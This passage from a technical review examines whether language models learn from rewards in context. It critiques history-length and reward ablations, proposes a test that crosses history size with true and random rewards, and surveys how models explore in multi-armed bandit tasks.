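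Losing the best attempt would hurt a reinforcement learner, but it would also hurt a model that ignores rewards and can recognise good work. Two more conditions would help to explain the drop, one showing the best three attempts and one showing a random three. If the best three restored full performance, the model would not need a long history, only a program that uses the reward to choose which attempts to show. If all three versions did equally badly, the number of attempts would be the more likely cause.

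Cutting the history less drastically seems not to hurt performance. In *Downstream-Aware Context Selection for Online In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhang and Chandra (2026) ran a similar loop with GPT-4.1 mini on 18 ScienceWorld tasks for 40 rounds. The first two columns of scores below are out of 100.

| Attempts in the prompt | Running maximum | Average attempt, rounds 19–40 | Tokens per run |
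|---|---|---|---|
| Latest 20 | 95.5 | 74.3 | 283,000 |
| Latest 12 | 96.1 | 76.0 | 194,000 |
| 12 chosen by similarity | 94.8 | 69.4 | 218,000 |

Dropping eight of the 20 attempts did not measurably hurt performance. Keeping a different 12 lowered the average attempt's score by almost seven points, although with 18 tasks that could be chance. The running maximum barely changed because it was already close to its ceiling. If the benefit of history levels off between three and 12 attempts, the short-history test shows only that three are too few.

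### Context windows of 8k, 16k and 32k tokens

Song and colleagues also varied the size of the context window for Qwen3-32B without its thinking mode. The AIME columns give the percentage of problems solved, and the writing columns give win rates in pairwise comparisons.

| Method | AIME, 8k | AIME, 16k | AIME, 32k | Writing, 8k | Writing, 16k | Writing, 32k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | 40.0 | 43.3 | 46.7 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
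| Self-Refine | 33.3 | 43.3 | 43.3 | 46.3 | 45.8 | 44.4 |
| Reflexion | 30.0 | 30.0 | 33.3 | 42.7 | 40.9 | 40.7 |

On AIME, the loop's score rises with each larger window, probably from 12 problems solved to 13 and then 14, since a year's AIME has 30 problems and every AIME score in the table is a multiple of one thirtieth. Two extra problems are very weak evidence that a larger window helps. Even if the loop solved all the same problems with the largest window as with the smallest, plus two more, both changes would favour the larger window by chance a quarter of the time. Self-Refine, which uses the model's own criticism, gained three problems over the same range, so the method built on rewards did not benefit most from a larger window.

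The larger window may have shown the model more of each past answer rather than more answers. In their mathematics experiments, Song and colleagues shortened past answers so that at least 32 would fit in the prompt. If they did this at every window size, each of 32 answers could average at most 256 tokens in an 8k window and 1,024 in a 32k window.

The loop's writing score is exactly 50.00 at every window size, and also for all four model settings in Song and colleagues' main comparison of open models. They don't say so, but the loop is almost certainly the reference against which the other rows' win rates are calculated, since a method compared with itself wins half the time by definition. The table therefore can't show whether the loop's writing improved with a larger window. That would take a direct comparison between passages it wrote with 32k and 8k windows.

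The rival methods' win rates fall slightly as the window grows, which could mean that the loop benefited more from the extra context. But Self-Refine's win rate at 32k is 46.0 in the main comparison and 44.4 in this table, although the setting should be the same. That 1.6-point difference is nearly as large as the whole decline from 8k to 32k (1.9 points).

### Self-Refine over a hundred rounds

Song and colleagues ran the preset loop and Self-Refine for another 50 rounds on the creative writing task, using GPT-4.1. Self-Refine had at first matched the loop's coherence score, but in the longer run it levelled off and then declined, while the loop kept improving. Song and colleagues suggest that Self-Refine declined because its prompt had grown so much.

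Both prompts grew, so length alone can't explain why only one method declined. Self-Refine's prompt probably grew faster, because each round adds a criticism as well as a draft. The criticisms might also do harm, for example if the model keeps acting on objections that no longer apply. The comparison also scores passages by the loop's own reward, which Self-Refine doesn't give the model, so its passages can become better in some other way, or just different, without scoring higher.

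Two further runs could separate these causes. The first would limit Self-Refine to its latest ten drafts and criticisms. If the decline disappeared, the growing prompt would be the cause. The second would run the loop for 100 rounds with random rewards. If the loop still kept improving, its advantage over Self-Refine would have little to do with reinforcement learning.

### Showing a random tenth of past successes

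Monea and colleagues found that showing a model less history can improve its accuracy. Their classification loop stored only correct answers. One version showed the model as many of the latest stored answers as fit in the context window, and the other showed it a new random tenth of all stored answers for each query. After the full run, the random tenth gave higher accuracy in eight of the ten combinations of two models and five tasks. On Banking77, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72% with the random tenth and 57% with the longer history.

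Accuracy also rose more steadily with the random tenth. Monea and colleagues measured stability as the rank correlation between accuracy and time, which is 1 if accuracy rises at every step. On the three tasks with the most labels, accuracy was more stable with the random tenth for all seven sizes of Qwen2.5 they tested. For the 7-billion-parameter version on Banking77, the correlation was 0.99 with the random tenth and 0.69 with the longer history.

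However, this comparison is flawed because the runs also differed in sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. The longer-history runs used 2.0 and the random-tenth runs used 1.0, and Monea and colleagues' tests show that higher temperatures make learning less stable. A second experiment keeps the temperature fixed and changes only the share of past successes shown. The table gives the number of wrong answers in 10,000 Banking77 queries.

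| Share of past successes shown | 1% | 5% | 10% | 50% | All that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6,841 | 5,251 | 4,613 | 4,777 | 5,806 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 7,095 | 5,882 | 5,261 | 5,195 | 9,796 |

Both models did best when they saw an intermediate share of the history. Their worse results with the largest shares, at the right end of the table, could be due to the long prompts or to a lack of variety, since a larger share makes the sets of examples more alike from one query to the next.

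Monea and colleagues tested a version of their method that needs less computation and helps to tell these apart. Instead of drawing a new sample for each query, the program kept eight histories, each containing its own random tenth of the successes, and picked one for each query. For a given number of successes, the model therefore saw about as many examples as in the original method. Llama did as well as before, with 4,597 errors, but Phi made 9,421. One of Phi's histories had become biased towards a single label, and the bias eventually spread to the others. With 128 histories, Phi made only 4,992 errors. So at least for the weaker model, much of the benefit comes from redrawing the sample, which keeps a biased history from reinforcing its own bias.

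Up to a point, more examples helped. When Monea and colleagues limited Llama's window while still sampling a tenth of its successes, it made 6,187 errors with 4k tokens (room for at least 34 examples), 5,601 with 8k and 4,613 with the full 128k. By the end of the 128k run, a random tenth came to about 540 examples. Which successes the program kept hardly mattered. With 8k tokens, Llama made 5,526 errors when the program kept the oldest successes and 5,731 when it kept the newest. The experiment varied the number and choice of examples almost separately, and the number had a much larger effect. But all the examples were correct, so the result is little evidence of how the model would respond to a history that mixes good attempts with bad ones.

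### How longer histories can hurt

*Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (2026) also found that Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct did not consistently benefit from seeing more past rounds. But removing the latest response from the prompt made both models clearly worse. The paper's explanation is that older rounds mostly repeat material that the latest response has already revised, which would make the added text redundant rather than harmful.

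Old failures in the context can hurt performance more than redundant text does. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that agents built on small language models tend to repeat a failed action they have just seen, and it attributes this to the word-for-word record of the failure. A longer history of failures would then keep leading the model to repeat them. An experimenter could test this by replacing each failed attempt with neutral text of the same length. If performance recovered, the content of the failures would be responsible, not the length of the prompt.

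Falling relevance could explain at least part of the decline that Jiang and colleagues saw in the later steps of their procedure. Their history holds similar questions rather than repeated tries at one question. The program retrieves the most similar questions available, so a history of ten has to include less relevant ones than a history of two. They also found that randomly chosen or dissimilar questions gave worse results. They attribute the decline to the model losing focus as its history fills with noisy and contradictory material.

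Comparing long and short prompts from ordinary runs is even riskier, because harder tasks tend to produce longer prompts. *ProgramDistill* (2026) tested nine models on repairs to web applications. Scores fell as the tasks required more repairs that depended on one another, even among runs with similar prompt lengths. Comparing the runs by length alone would have attributed the effect of task difficulty to prompt length.

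Small samples are also a problem. In *CheeseBench* (2026), which adapts behavioural experiments on rodents for language models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B tended to score better with a shorter history. But with only 15 trials per environment and condition, each estimate has a margin of error of up to 25 percentage points. The models are also dated. Song and colleagues varied the history with GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen3-32B, and Monea and colleagues with versions of Qwen2.5 up to 72 billion parameters, so their results are weak evidence of how the strongest models of 2026 handle long histories.

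### Why growth with history does not single out reinforcement learning

Ordinary in-context learning also improves with more examples. Monea and colleagues cite two 2024 studies, by Bertsch and colleagues and by Agarwal and colleagues, in which performance kept rising with hundreds or thousands of demonstrations. In their own experiments, they set an upper bound by filling Llama 3.1 8B's prompt with as many correctly labelled examples as would fit. Accuracy on Banking77 was 85%, compared with 17% with no examples and about 66% for their best loop. The model received no rewards and made no attempts of its own, so this improvement can't be reinforcement learning.

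A failure to improve with more history doesn't rule out reinforcement learning either, because a system trained for ICRL can still make poor use of a long history. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) tested networks trained specifically for ICRL in games with unfamiliar partners. On one hard layout, a network trained by algorithm distillation scored −7.9 with a history of 500 steps and −8.8 with 2,000, while another kind of network improved from −15.9 to −8.7 over the same range. Even histories of 10,000 steps did not change the overall result in the hardest settings.

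How much a model benefits from more history is very weak evidence about whether it is doing reinforcement learning or imitation, because imitators can also benefit and reinforcement learners can fail to.

### Crossing history size with true and false rewards

A sharper test is whether true rewards help the model more as the history grows. An imitator gains from each additional attempt whatever its reward, but a reinforcement learner should gain more when the rewards are true, because each true reward is further evidence about what works.

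The experimenter collects one pool of attempts per problem and builds prompts with, say, four or 64 of them, first with true rewards and then with random ones. Let S(k, true) be the average score of new attempts when the prompt shows k past attempts with true rewards, and S(k, random) the score when it shows the same attempts with random rewards. The quantity of interest is the *interaction*:

interaction = [S(64, true) − S(64, random)] − [S(4, true) − S(4, random)].

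The scores in this table are invented to show how the test works.

| Invented model | 4 attempts, true | 4 attempts, random | 64 attempts, true | 64 attempts, random | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 39 | 58 | 57 | 0 |
| B | 42 | 38 | 60 | 40 | 16 |
| C | 46 | 36 | 64 | 54 | 0 |

With true rewards, all three models gain 18 points from the longer history, so the duck test's history sign would not distinguish them. Model A gains just as much with random rewards, as an imitator would. Model B gains almost nothing unless the rewards are true. Model C uses the rewards, since true ones raise its score by ten points at both history sizes, but 64 rewards help it no more than four do. It might respond only to the rewards of the last few attempts. An experimenter should therefore report the score gap between true and random rewards at each history size, as well as the interaction.

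This design needs no padding because, at each size, the true and random prompts contain the same attempts and nearly the same number of tokens. The general benefit of more examples and the general harm of a longer prompt therefore mostly cancel out when the two prompts are compared. A long prompt could still make the rewards themselves harder to use, which would shrink the gap at 64.

If the experimenter makes the random rewards by shuffling the true ones within each prompt, on average one attempt keeps its own reward, whether the history has 4 attempts or 64. That is a quarter of the short history but only 1/64 of the long one. If the gap between scores with true and random rewards is proportional to the share of misplaced rewards, it will be about 31% larger at 64 attempts even though the model responds to rewards in the same way. Drawing the random rewards from the whole pool avoids this.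 The problems also need to be hard enough that scores don't approach 100%, which would leave little room to measure any further gain from true rewards.

A positive interaction would show that the model benefits more from the rewards when it sees more of them, but not which algorithm it uses. A model that copied the highest-rewarded attempt would also produce this interaction. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of k attempts averages k/(k + 1), or 0.80 for four attempts and 0.98 for 64. With random rewards, the copied attempt averages 0.50, so the gap between real and random rewards grows from 0.30 to 0.48.

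The test also needs more data than a simple reward ablation, because the interaction is a difference between two differences. The estimate from Kwon and colleagues' MBPP+ data put the standard deviation of one paired difference at about 0.22. If the two differences vary independently, the standard deviation of the interaction is 0.22 × √2, or about 0.31. Detecting an interaction of ten percentage points with 80% power would then take

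n ≈ (2.8 × 0.31 / 0.10)² ≈ 75 problems,

about twice as many as for a simple difference of the same size. An interaction of five points would take about 300.

Existing experiments only partly carry out this test. In Monea and colleagues' sampled histories with all attempts, the gap between true and reversed rewards on Banking77 grew from zero to 18 points. But the gap had to start at zero because there was no history yet, so any use of the rewards would have made it grow. The test needs at least two histories that contain attempts. Kwon and colleagues used fixed histories of five and ten attempts, but in separate experiments with different measures. Song and colleagues shortened the history in one ablation and set the rewards to zero in another. Running the loop with the latest three attempts and zero rewards would complete their two-by-two design, although random rewards would be a better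 control.

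## Measuring exploration in bandit tasks

It is still unclear whether the model trades exploration against exploitation, which is one of the signs in Song and colleagues' duck test. Their feedback loop is poorly suited to testing this because one version of the prompt tells the model when to explore. Bandit tasks are better because they involve almost nothing besides this tradeoff. Chen, Lv and Xie (2026) explain in *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* that bandits give immediate feedback and have no long chains of situations to plan through. Choosing one arm doesn't change the rewards from the others, so the only good reason to choose an arm that looks worse is to learn more about it.

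### Four ways to choose an arm

Let m_a be the average reward of arm a so far and n_a the number of times the player has chosen it. Four standard rules use these numbers differently.

- *Greedy* tries each arm once, then always chooses the arm with the highest m_a.
- *Epsilon-greedy* chooses an arm at random with a small probability ε and is otherwise greedy.
- *Upper confidence bound (UCB)* chooses the arm with the highest m_a + √(C/n_a). The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as the player tries the arm more often. C is a constant that sets the size of the bonus.
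- *Thompson sampling* keeps a belief about each arm's true average, draws one value from each belief and chooses the arm with the highest draw. If every average from 0 to 1 was equally likely at the start, the belief about an arm with s successes and f failures is a Beta(s + 1, f + 1) distribution.

Suppose arm A has given a reward in 6 of 10 tries and arm B in 1 of 2. The greedy rule chooses A, because 0.6 is more than 0.5. Epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.1 chooses B 5% of the time. UCB with C = 1 chooses B, because B scores 0.5 + √(1/2) = 1.21 and A scores 0.6 + √(1/10) = 0.92. Thompson sampling chooses B about 38% of the time, because two tries leave a wide range of plausible averages for B.

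Epsilon-greedy keeps testing bad arms at a constant rate, while UCB and Thompson sampling test an arm less as the evidence against it grows.

### Regret, suffix failures and failure to settle

*Regret* is the expected reward a player loses by not always choosing the best arm. If μ* is the best arm's true average and μ_(a_t) is that of the arm chosen in round t, regret after T rounds is

R_T = T × μ* − E[μ_(a_1) + … + μ_(a_T)].

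Regret on a given task grows with the logarithm of T for UCB and Thompson sampling, but in proportion to T for the greedy rule, because in some runs the greedy player never leaves a bad arm.

Measuring this difference with a language model takes many runs. *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) used five arms in its main test. The best arm gives a reward of 1 in 60% of rounds and the others in 40%, and most runs last 100 rounds. The paper rescales the average reward so that a bad arm scores 0 on average and the best arm scores 1. Random variation in the rewards alone gives a run's rescaled reward a standard deviation of about 0.25. If half the runs settle on the best arm and half on a bad one, the standard deviation is about 0.56.

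At this length, Thompson sampling has a median reward of 0.47 and the greedy rule 0.40. Detecting a shortfall of 0.07 in a model that behaves like the greedy rule would take about (2.8 × 0.56 / 0.07)² ≈ 500 runs, or 50,000 queries for a single prompt. The two rules score similarly because Thompson sampling loses reward early while it explores, and the greedy rule loses reward later through its mistakes. In a 500-round bandit with the same gap between arms, *DORA Explorer* (Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino, 2026) reports a regret of 48.5 for the greedy rule and 25.7 for Thompson sampling.

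Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore use two measures that reveal trouble sooner. The *suffix-failure frequency* is the share of runs in which the player never chooses the best arm from round t to the end, usually with t = T/2. The second measure detects players who never settle. It takes the share of rounds that went to the least-chosen arm, averages it over runs and multiplies it by the number of arms, K:

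K × MinFrac = K × average over runs of (smallest n_a / T).

A value of 1 means the player chose all arms equally often. Thompson sampling scores 0.28 on the five-arm task after 100 rounds, and purely random choice would score about 0.74.

### How a greedy player loses the best arm

On the five-arm task, a greedy player tries each arm once. The best arm pays 0 on that first try with probability 0.4. At least one of the other four pays 1 with probability 1 − 0.6⁴, or about 0.87. If both happen, the player never returns to the best arm, for the same reason as in the two-button example. The probability of this is

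0.4 × (1 − 0.6⁴) ≈ 0.35.

In Krishnamurthy and colleagues' simulations, the greedy rule had suffix failures in 48% of runs. The extra failures come from runs in which the best arm gives rewards at first, but a later streak without rewards lowers its average below another arm's.

With 20 runs, a measured failure rate near 35% has a standard error of about 11 points. That is enough to distinguish a greedy player from Thompson sampling, which fails in 1% of runs, but not from a player that fails half as often as the greedy one. Players that ignore rewards are also useful baselines. A player that picks one arm at the start and never changes fails in 80% of runs if the best arm's position is random. A player that chooses at random every round almost never fails.

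### What GPT-4 did in 2024

Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, all now obsolete. They built 32 prompts by combining five two-way choices. The setting was either buttons or advertisements, and the prompt included either a neutral description or a hint to balance exploration and exploitation. Past rounds appeared as a raw list or as a summary of how often each arm was chosen and its average reward. The researchers asked the model to answer with or without step-by-step reasoning, and to give either a single arm or a probability for each arm.

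Most runs used temperature 0, at which the model always gives its most likely output. Random sampling then can't make the model switch arms, so any exploration has to come from its response to the history. At temperature 1, a model that gives one arm a 90% probability will press another arm in about one round in ten, much like epsilon-greedy, even when it has nothing to learn from doing so. But temperature 0 also rules out the random draws that Thompson sampling needs. Asking the model for probabilities avoids this problem, because the program can then use them to draw the arm at random.

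The table shows results from ten 100-round runs of GPT-4 and 1,000 runs of each standard rule. "Greedy rounds" are those in which the player chose an arm with the highest average so far.

| Player | Median reward | Suffix failures | K × MinFrac | Greedy rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 0.47 | 1% | 0.28 | 62% |
| UCB | 0.55 | 2% | 0.18 | 76% |
| Greedy | 0.40 | 48% | 0.05 | 100% |
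| GPT-4, basic prompt | 0.63 | 50% | 0.03 | 52% |
| The same at temperature 1 | 0.70 | 40% | 0.04 | 46% |
| Basic prompt, answers as probabilities | 0.33 | 0% | 0.41 | 45% |
| Basic prompt with summary | 0.60 | 60% | 0.07 | 99% |
| Hint, summary and reasoning | 0.68 | 30% | 0.09 | 93% |
| The same, with a final reminder to reason | 0.47 | 0% | 0.33 | 69% |

The basic prompt uses the buttons, a neutral description and the raw history, and asks for one arm without reasoning. In a longer test of 20 runs with 500 rounds each, it led to suffix failures in more than 60% of runs. Only the prompt in the last row avoided both kinds of failure. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did worse than GPT-4 throughout.

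Reward can be a misleading measure over 100 rounds. In the reward column, the one prompt that explored well has a lower median than the basic prompt, which failed in half its runs. Ten runs is also a small sample for the other columns. No failures in ten runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 26% (at 95% confidence), so Krishnamurthy and colleagues repeated the successful prompt in 40 runs of 200 rounds, of which one failed.

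An easier version of the task hides poor exploration. In a version with four arms, where the best arm gave a reward 75% of the time and the others 25%, most of the GPT-4 prompts did well while behaving almost greedily. A greedy player has only a 14% chance of abandoning the best arm after its first tries, by the same calculation as before. Single choices are also an unreliable measure of exploration, because they depend on the history shown. When Krishnamurthy and colleagues gave players ready-made histories of 30 rounds and asked for one choice, UCB chose the least-tried arm in 46% of cases for one kind of history and in 9% for another.

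### Rigid choices in newer models

In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) tested GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek on a two-armed bandit, with 200 runs of 100 rounds per condition. The models had to answer with a single token, so they couldn't reason first. When both arms gave a reward 25% of the time and the temperature was 0, 90% to 97% of runs had the model choosing the same arm in at least 80% of rounds. After a round without a reward, DeepSeek and Gemini switched arms 3% of the time, and GPT-4.1 switched 9% of the time.

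Staying with one arm didn't reduce the expected reward, since the arms were equal. But the models had no way to determine that, and when one arm gives a reward only one time in four, the other could be much better. The models also nearly always chose X, the first-named arm, in the first round. In one setting, DeepSeek nevertheless split its choices evenly between the arms across all runs, but the split varied greatly from run to run. It must therefore have left X early in many runs and then stayed with Y. This is consistent with switching arms until one gives a reward and then staying with it, which would be a crude use of the reward.

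In the second condition, X gave a reward 75% of the time and Y 25%. At temperature 0, the three models chose the better arm in 95% to 98% of rounds. This does not establish that they learned from the rewards, because a model that ignored every reward and always chose X would have scored 100%. Y should have been the better arm in half the runs.

Wang and colleagues explain the rigidity with a fitted learning model. After each choice, it moves the chosen arm's value, V, a fraction of the way toward the reward received. The probability of choosing Y depends on τ × (V_Y − V_X), where a high τ means nearly deterministic choice. They limited τ to a maximum of 5, and almost every estimate came out above 4.98. They interpret this as genuine determinism, but estimates so close to the limit can't show how large τ really is. The limit also prevents the fitted model from repeating choices as often as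 the language models do. If the current arm has a value of 0.25 and an untried arm has a value of 0, τ = 5 predicts staying with the current arm only 78% of the time, whereas DeepSeek stayed after 97% of its losses. The language models may have a separate tendency to repeat their last choice, which Wang and colleagues suggest adding to the fitted model in future work.

*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests models by having them delegate 50 arithmetic questions, one at a time, to either of two other agents. Peer A answers correctly 60% of the time and Peer B 50%. The prompt states how often each peer has been right and warns that a peer with few attempts may be underexplored. Even with this information, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5, over 30 runs each, tended to send nearly all the questions to one peer, often the worse one. GPT-5 explored somewhat more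 than the other two in several versions of the task, but still often settled too early.

This mistake has a small effect, since always choosing the worse peer loses only five correct answers out of 50 on average. Even a player who gave each peer 25 questions would measure the ten-point difference between them with a standard error of 14 points. Choi and colleagues compare the models with UCB, which spread its choices much more evenly, largely because it was still exploring. After 25 questions to each peer, its uncertainty bonus is about 0.40, four times the true difference between the peers. The test therefore shows that the models commit early, but it is too short to show how much better they could have done.

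GPT-5 was the strongest model tested in these experiments. Stronger models have since been released, so the results can't show whether the strongest models of 2026 also commit early.

### Directed and random exploration

Psychologists distinguish two ways of exploring. In *directed exploration*, a player chooses an arm because its reward is uncertain, as UCB does. In *random exploration*, the player's choices become noisier, so it sometimes picks an arm that looks worse, as epsilon-greedy does.

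One way to separate them is to fit a formula to the player's choices. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, used

P(choose k) ∝ exp(β × [Q_k + φ × S_k + ρ × repeat_k]).

Q_k is the estimated average reward of arm k, and S_k is the uncertainty in that estimate. repeat_k is 1 if the player chose arm k in the previous round and 0 otherwise. A positive φ indicates directed exploration, a low β indicates random exploration, and a positive ρ indicates a habit of repeating the last choice.

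One study compared language models with 45 people on two-armed bandit games of ten rounds. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 showed more random exploration and less directed exploration than people. Prompting them to reason moved all three towards the human pattern and raised DeepSeek's directed exploration above the human level. The effect also appeared in models with built-in reasoning. With its reasoning set to high, o3-mini showed more directed exploration and less random exploration than people.

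Most of this progress disappeared on a harder task. It has four arms whose average rewards drift over 300 rounds, so a player has to keep rechecking arms it has neglected. Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 had negative values of φ even when they reasoned, which means they avoided uncertain arms. The 31 human players had lower regret than every model and standard algorithm. Zhang and colleagues ran only 15 games per model setting, so small differences between models mean little.

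The fitted β is low whenever the estimated averages predict a player's choices poorly, so a model that misreads its history or is biased toward a particular arm can appear to explore randomly.

The *horizon task* avoids part of this problem by changing how much the information is worth. A player first makes four forced choices between two arms, either two of each or three of one and one of the other. Then the player has either one free choice or six. With one choice left, information is useless, because there is no later round to use it in. With six left, it can pay off. Only the first free choice counts, and two differences summarise the result:

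directed exploration = P(less-seen arm | six choices left) − P(less-seen arm | one choice left),

random exploration = P(worse-looking arm | six choices left) − P(worse-looking arm | one choice left).

The first uses games with unequal information and the second uses games with equal information. Suppose a model chooses the less-seen arm 70% of the time both with six choices left and with one choice left. The difference is zero, so the model has a general preference for unfamiliar arms, although the six-choice rate alone would look like strong exploration. Position preferences, arithmetic errors and sampling noise also largely cancel out if they are the same at both horizons.

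Both differences are reliably positive in people. *Random Exploration is Random* (2026) confirmed this in a combined dataset of 1,392 participants, and trained neural networks on the choices to find patterns the standard model of the task misses. The same check would be useful for language models, because a network could detect whether seemingly random choices depend on an arm's name or place in the prompt.

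Researchers have used the horizon task on language models since *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022). Zhang and colleagues summarise that paper's results as limited directed exploration. *CogBench* (2024) includes the task in a set of psychological tests for language models and runs 100 simulations by default. With 100 games per condition, the standard error of each of the two differences can be as high as seven points, so a weak effect would be easy to miss.

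*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) separates gathering evidence from interpreting it. In the task, one of four buttons lights up red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player samples buttons for 2 to 15 rounds without earning anything, then names the biased button. Up to three buttons may be unavailable in any round. The researchers compared 46 people with 36 combinations of model and setting.

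An optimal player would succeed in 67.8% of games. People succeeded in about 61%, and the best models, such as GPT-5 mini, did about as well. Across eight models, extended reasoning reduced the loss from poor interpretation by 10.9 percentage points but the loss from poor sampling by only 3.0 points. Every model sampled worse than people. GPT-5 without extended reasoning sampled almost independently of the evidence and named the right button in about half of the 15-round games.

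For these probabilities, the best strategy is to sample whichever available button is most likely to be the biased one. A player who explored by testing less likely buttons would do worse, so poor sampling here doesn't mean too little exploration. The experiment does show that reasoning helps models interpret evidence more than it helps them decide what evidence to collect. Reasoning may therefore improve bandit results partly by helping models interpret rewards correctly.

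### Other causes of good and bad exploration

A model's preference for a name or position can make it succeed or fail at a bandit task. In Choi and colleagues' experiment, Qwen2.5-7B often asked Peer A almost all its questions, even when A was right 10% of the time and Peer B 50%. They attribute this to an overreaction to early results. But A's first answer was wrong 90% of the time, so a preference for the name "Peer A", or for whichever peer comes first, seems more likely.

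A preference may also explain Qwen3-4B's surprising success in *TextBandit* (Lim, Damerla and colleagues, 2025). The model chose the best arm in 89.2% of rounds, compared with 51.1% for Thompson sampling, but in the two-arm version the better arm was always number 2. The comparison with the algorithms is doubtful too. Random choice picked the best arm 31.8% of the time, which is about what an average over games with two to five arms would give, whereas two arms alone would give about 50%. The reported total reward of 11,150 in 12,500 rounds is also far too high for an arm that pays 65% of the time, and it equals the number of best-arm choices.

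A simple control is to take one fixed history and swap the two arms' outcomes, so that everything the prompt recorded about X is now about Y and the reverse. If X looked better in the original history, then

reward-following = P(choose X | original history) − P(choose X | swapped history).

A model scores 0 if it always chooses X and 1 if it always chooses the arm with the better record. The test needs only two prompts per history, but it measures only whether the model uses rewards and does not measure exploration.

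*Arithmetic errors* matter when the prompt contains the raw history, because the model has to count each arm's successes and failures itself. In the GPT-4 table, adding a summary to the basic prompt raised the share of greedy rounds from 52% to 99%. So GPT-4 followed the averages once it had them, and difficulty counting probably explains at least part of its trouble with the raw list.

A summary also does some of the learning for the model. Its counts and averages contain everything the history reveals about the arms, so the model only has to choose one. Krishnamurthy and colleagues conclude that the summary is essential. It may well help, but their comparison is weak evidence that GPT-4 needed it. Their successful prompt had suffix failures in one of 40 runs with the summary and about five of 40 with the raw history instead. If the two prompts were equally good, chance would produce a split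 at least this uneven about one time in five. The raw-history version also had the higher median reward, 0.65 against 0.54.

*Recited algorithms* are a problem because bandits appear in so many textbooks that a model may recognise the task and apply a rule it has read about. Krishnamurthy and colleagues point out that both their hint and their advertising story could prompt this, since companies use bandit algorithms to recommend content. A model that applies UCB from memory still uses the rewards, but its success is weak evidence of how it would explore in a task it doesn't recognise.

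A language model can know an exploration rule and still fail to follow it. Choi and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B a choice between peers with success rates of 60% and 40%, and counted the runs in which it mostly chose the worse peer in the last ten rounds. This happened in 50% of runs with the ordinary prompt, in 23% when the prompt included the UCB formula, and in none when a calculator supplied the UCB scores. With the calculator, the model doesn't have to do the arithmetic, but it also doesn't have to decide how to explore, because it only has to pick the larger of two numbers.

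*Sampling noise* can add exploration that the model lacks. Gurjar and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B for 500 rounds at several temperatures, with 20 runs at each temperature. Their figures suggest that the best arm gave a reward 60% of the time and the others 40%, as in the five-arm task.

| Player | Suffix failures | Rounds on the best arm | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, temperature 0 | 90% | 10% | 90.0 |
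| Llama 3.1 8B, temperature 1 | 85% | 13% | 86.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, temperature 1.5 | 0% | 68% | 34.6 |
| Greedy | 47% | 52% | 48.5 |
| Thompson sampling | 0% | 74% | 25.7 |

At temperature 0, the figures exactly match those of a model that chose a bad arm in all 500 rounds of 18 runs and the best arm in all 500 rounds of the other two. The model apparently picked an arm at the start and never tried another. That is worse than a greedy strategy, which at least tries every arm once.

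The same model would seem to explore if tested only at temperature 1.5, and to be unable to do the task if tested only at temperature 0. Higher temperatures don't help every model, though. In Wang and colleagues' unequal condition, Gemini 2.5 fell from 74 rewards per 100 rounds at temperature 0 to 50 at temperature 2. They attribute the drop to invalid answers in about 2% of rounds, but those could directly account for only two of the 24 lost rewards. The model also switched arms after 32% of its wins, which is a more likely cause.

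### Why poor exploration doesn't rule out learning from reward

A greedy player is a reinforcement learner, though a poor one. In Gurjar and colleagues' simulations, the greedy rule spent 52% of rounds on the best arm, and without the rewards it could not have beaten the 20% expected by chance. A language model that did the same would meet the definition of ICRL, because it would use its earlier rewards to make better choices. Suffix failures are evidence against the stronger claim that the model runs an algorithm such as UCB or Thompson sampling.

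The share of greedy rounds helps to interpret a suffix failure. GPT-4 with the basic prompt and a summary failed in 60% of runs while choosing the arm with the best record 99% of the time, so it followed rewards but didn't explore. With the raw history, it failed about as often but chose the arm with the best record only 52% of the time, so it often stayed with an arm that had a worse record. Misreading the history or a habit of repeating itself would explain this, and either would be evidence against reinforcement learning.

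Llama's improvement at temperature 1.5 is better evidence for learning from reward than any of the successes at temperature 0. Noise makes a model try more arms, but noise alone would put it on the best arm in only about 20% of rounds. A model that merely copied the most common arm in its history would do no better, since it would settle on the best arm in about one run in five. With 20 runs, the standard error of that share is at most nine points, so the measured 68% is more than five standard errors above it. A preference for one position can't explain the result either, because the model was usually on a bad arm at temperature 0. The model must therefore have stayed on the best arm because of the rewards it received after noise led it to try that arm.

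Good exploration is weak evidence for any particular algorithm. In *RIE-Greedy*, Li, Kostyuk and colleagues (2026) study a program that always chooses the arm with the highest estimated reward, but gets its estimates from a statistical model whose fitting is partly random. They prove that with two arms, this is equivalent to Thompson sampling. A language model that makes random errors when reading its history could explore for a similar reason, without representing its uncertainty. Distinguishing these possibilities requires testing whether the model's choices are consistent with Bayesian beliefs.

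## Measuring exploration in open-ended tasks

In a bandit task, two choices are the same if the model picks the same arm both times. Writing programs, writing stories and designing experiments have no list of arms, so an experimenter has to decide what makes two attempts different before measuring how much a model explores.

### When two attempts count as different

Here are three attempts at the Game of 24 with the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13:

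- A: 9 + 10 = 19, then 19 − 13 = 6, then 6 × 4 = 24
- B: 13 − 10 = 3, then 9 − 3 = 6, then 6 × 4 = 24
- C: 9 + 10 = 19, then 19 − 13 = 6, then 6 + 4 = 10

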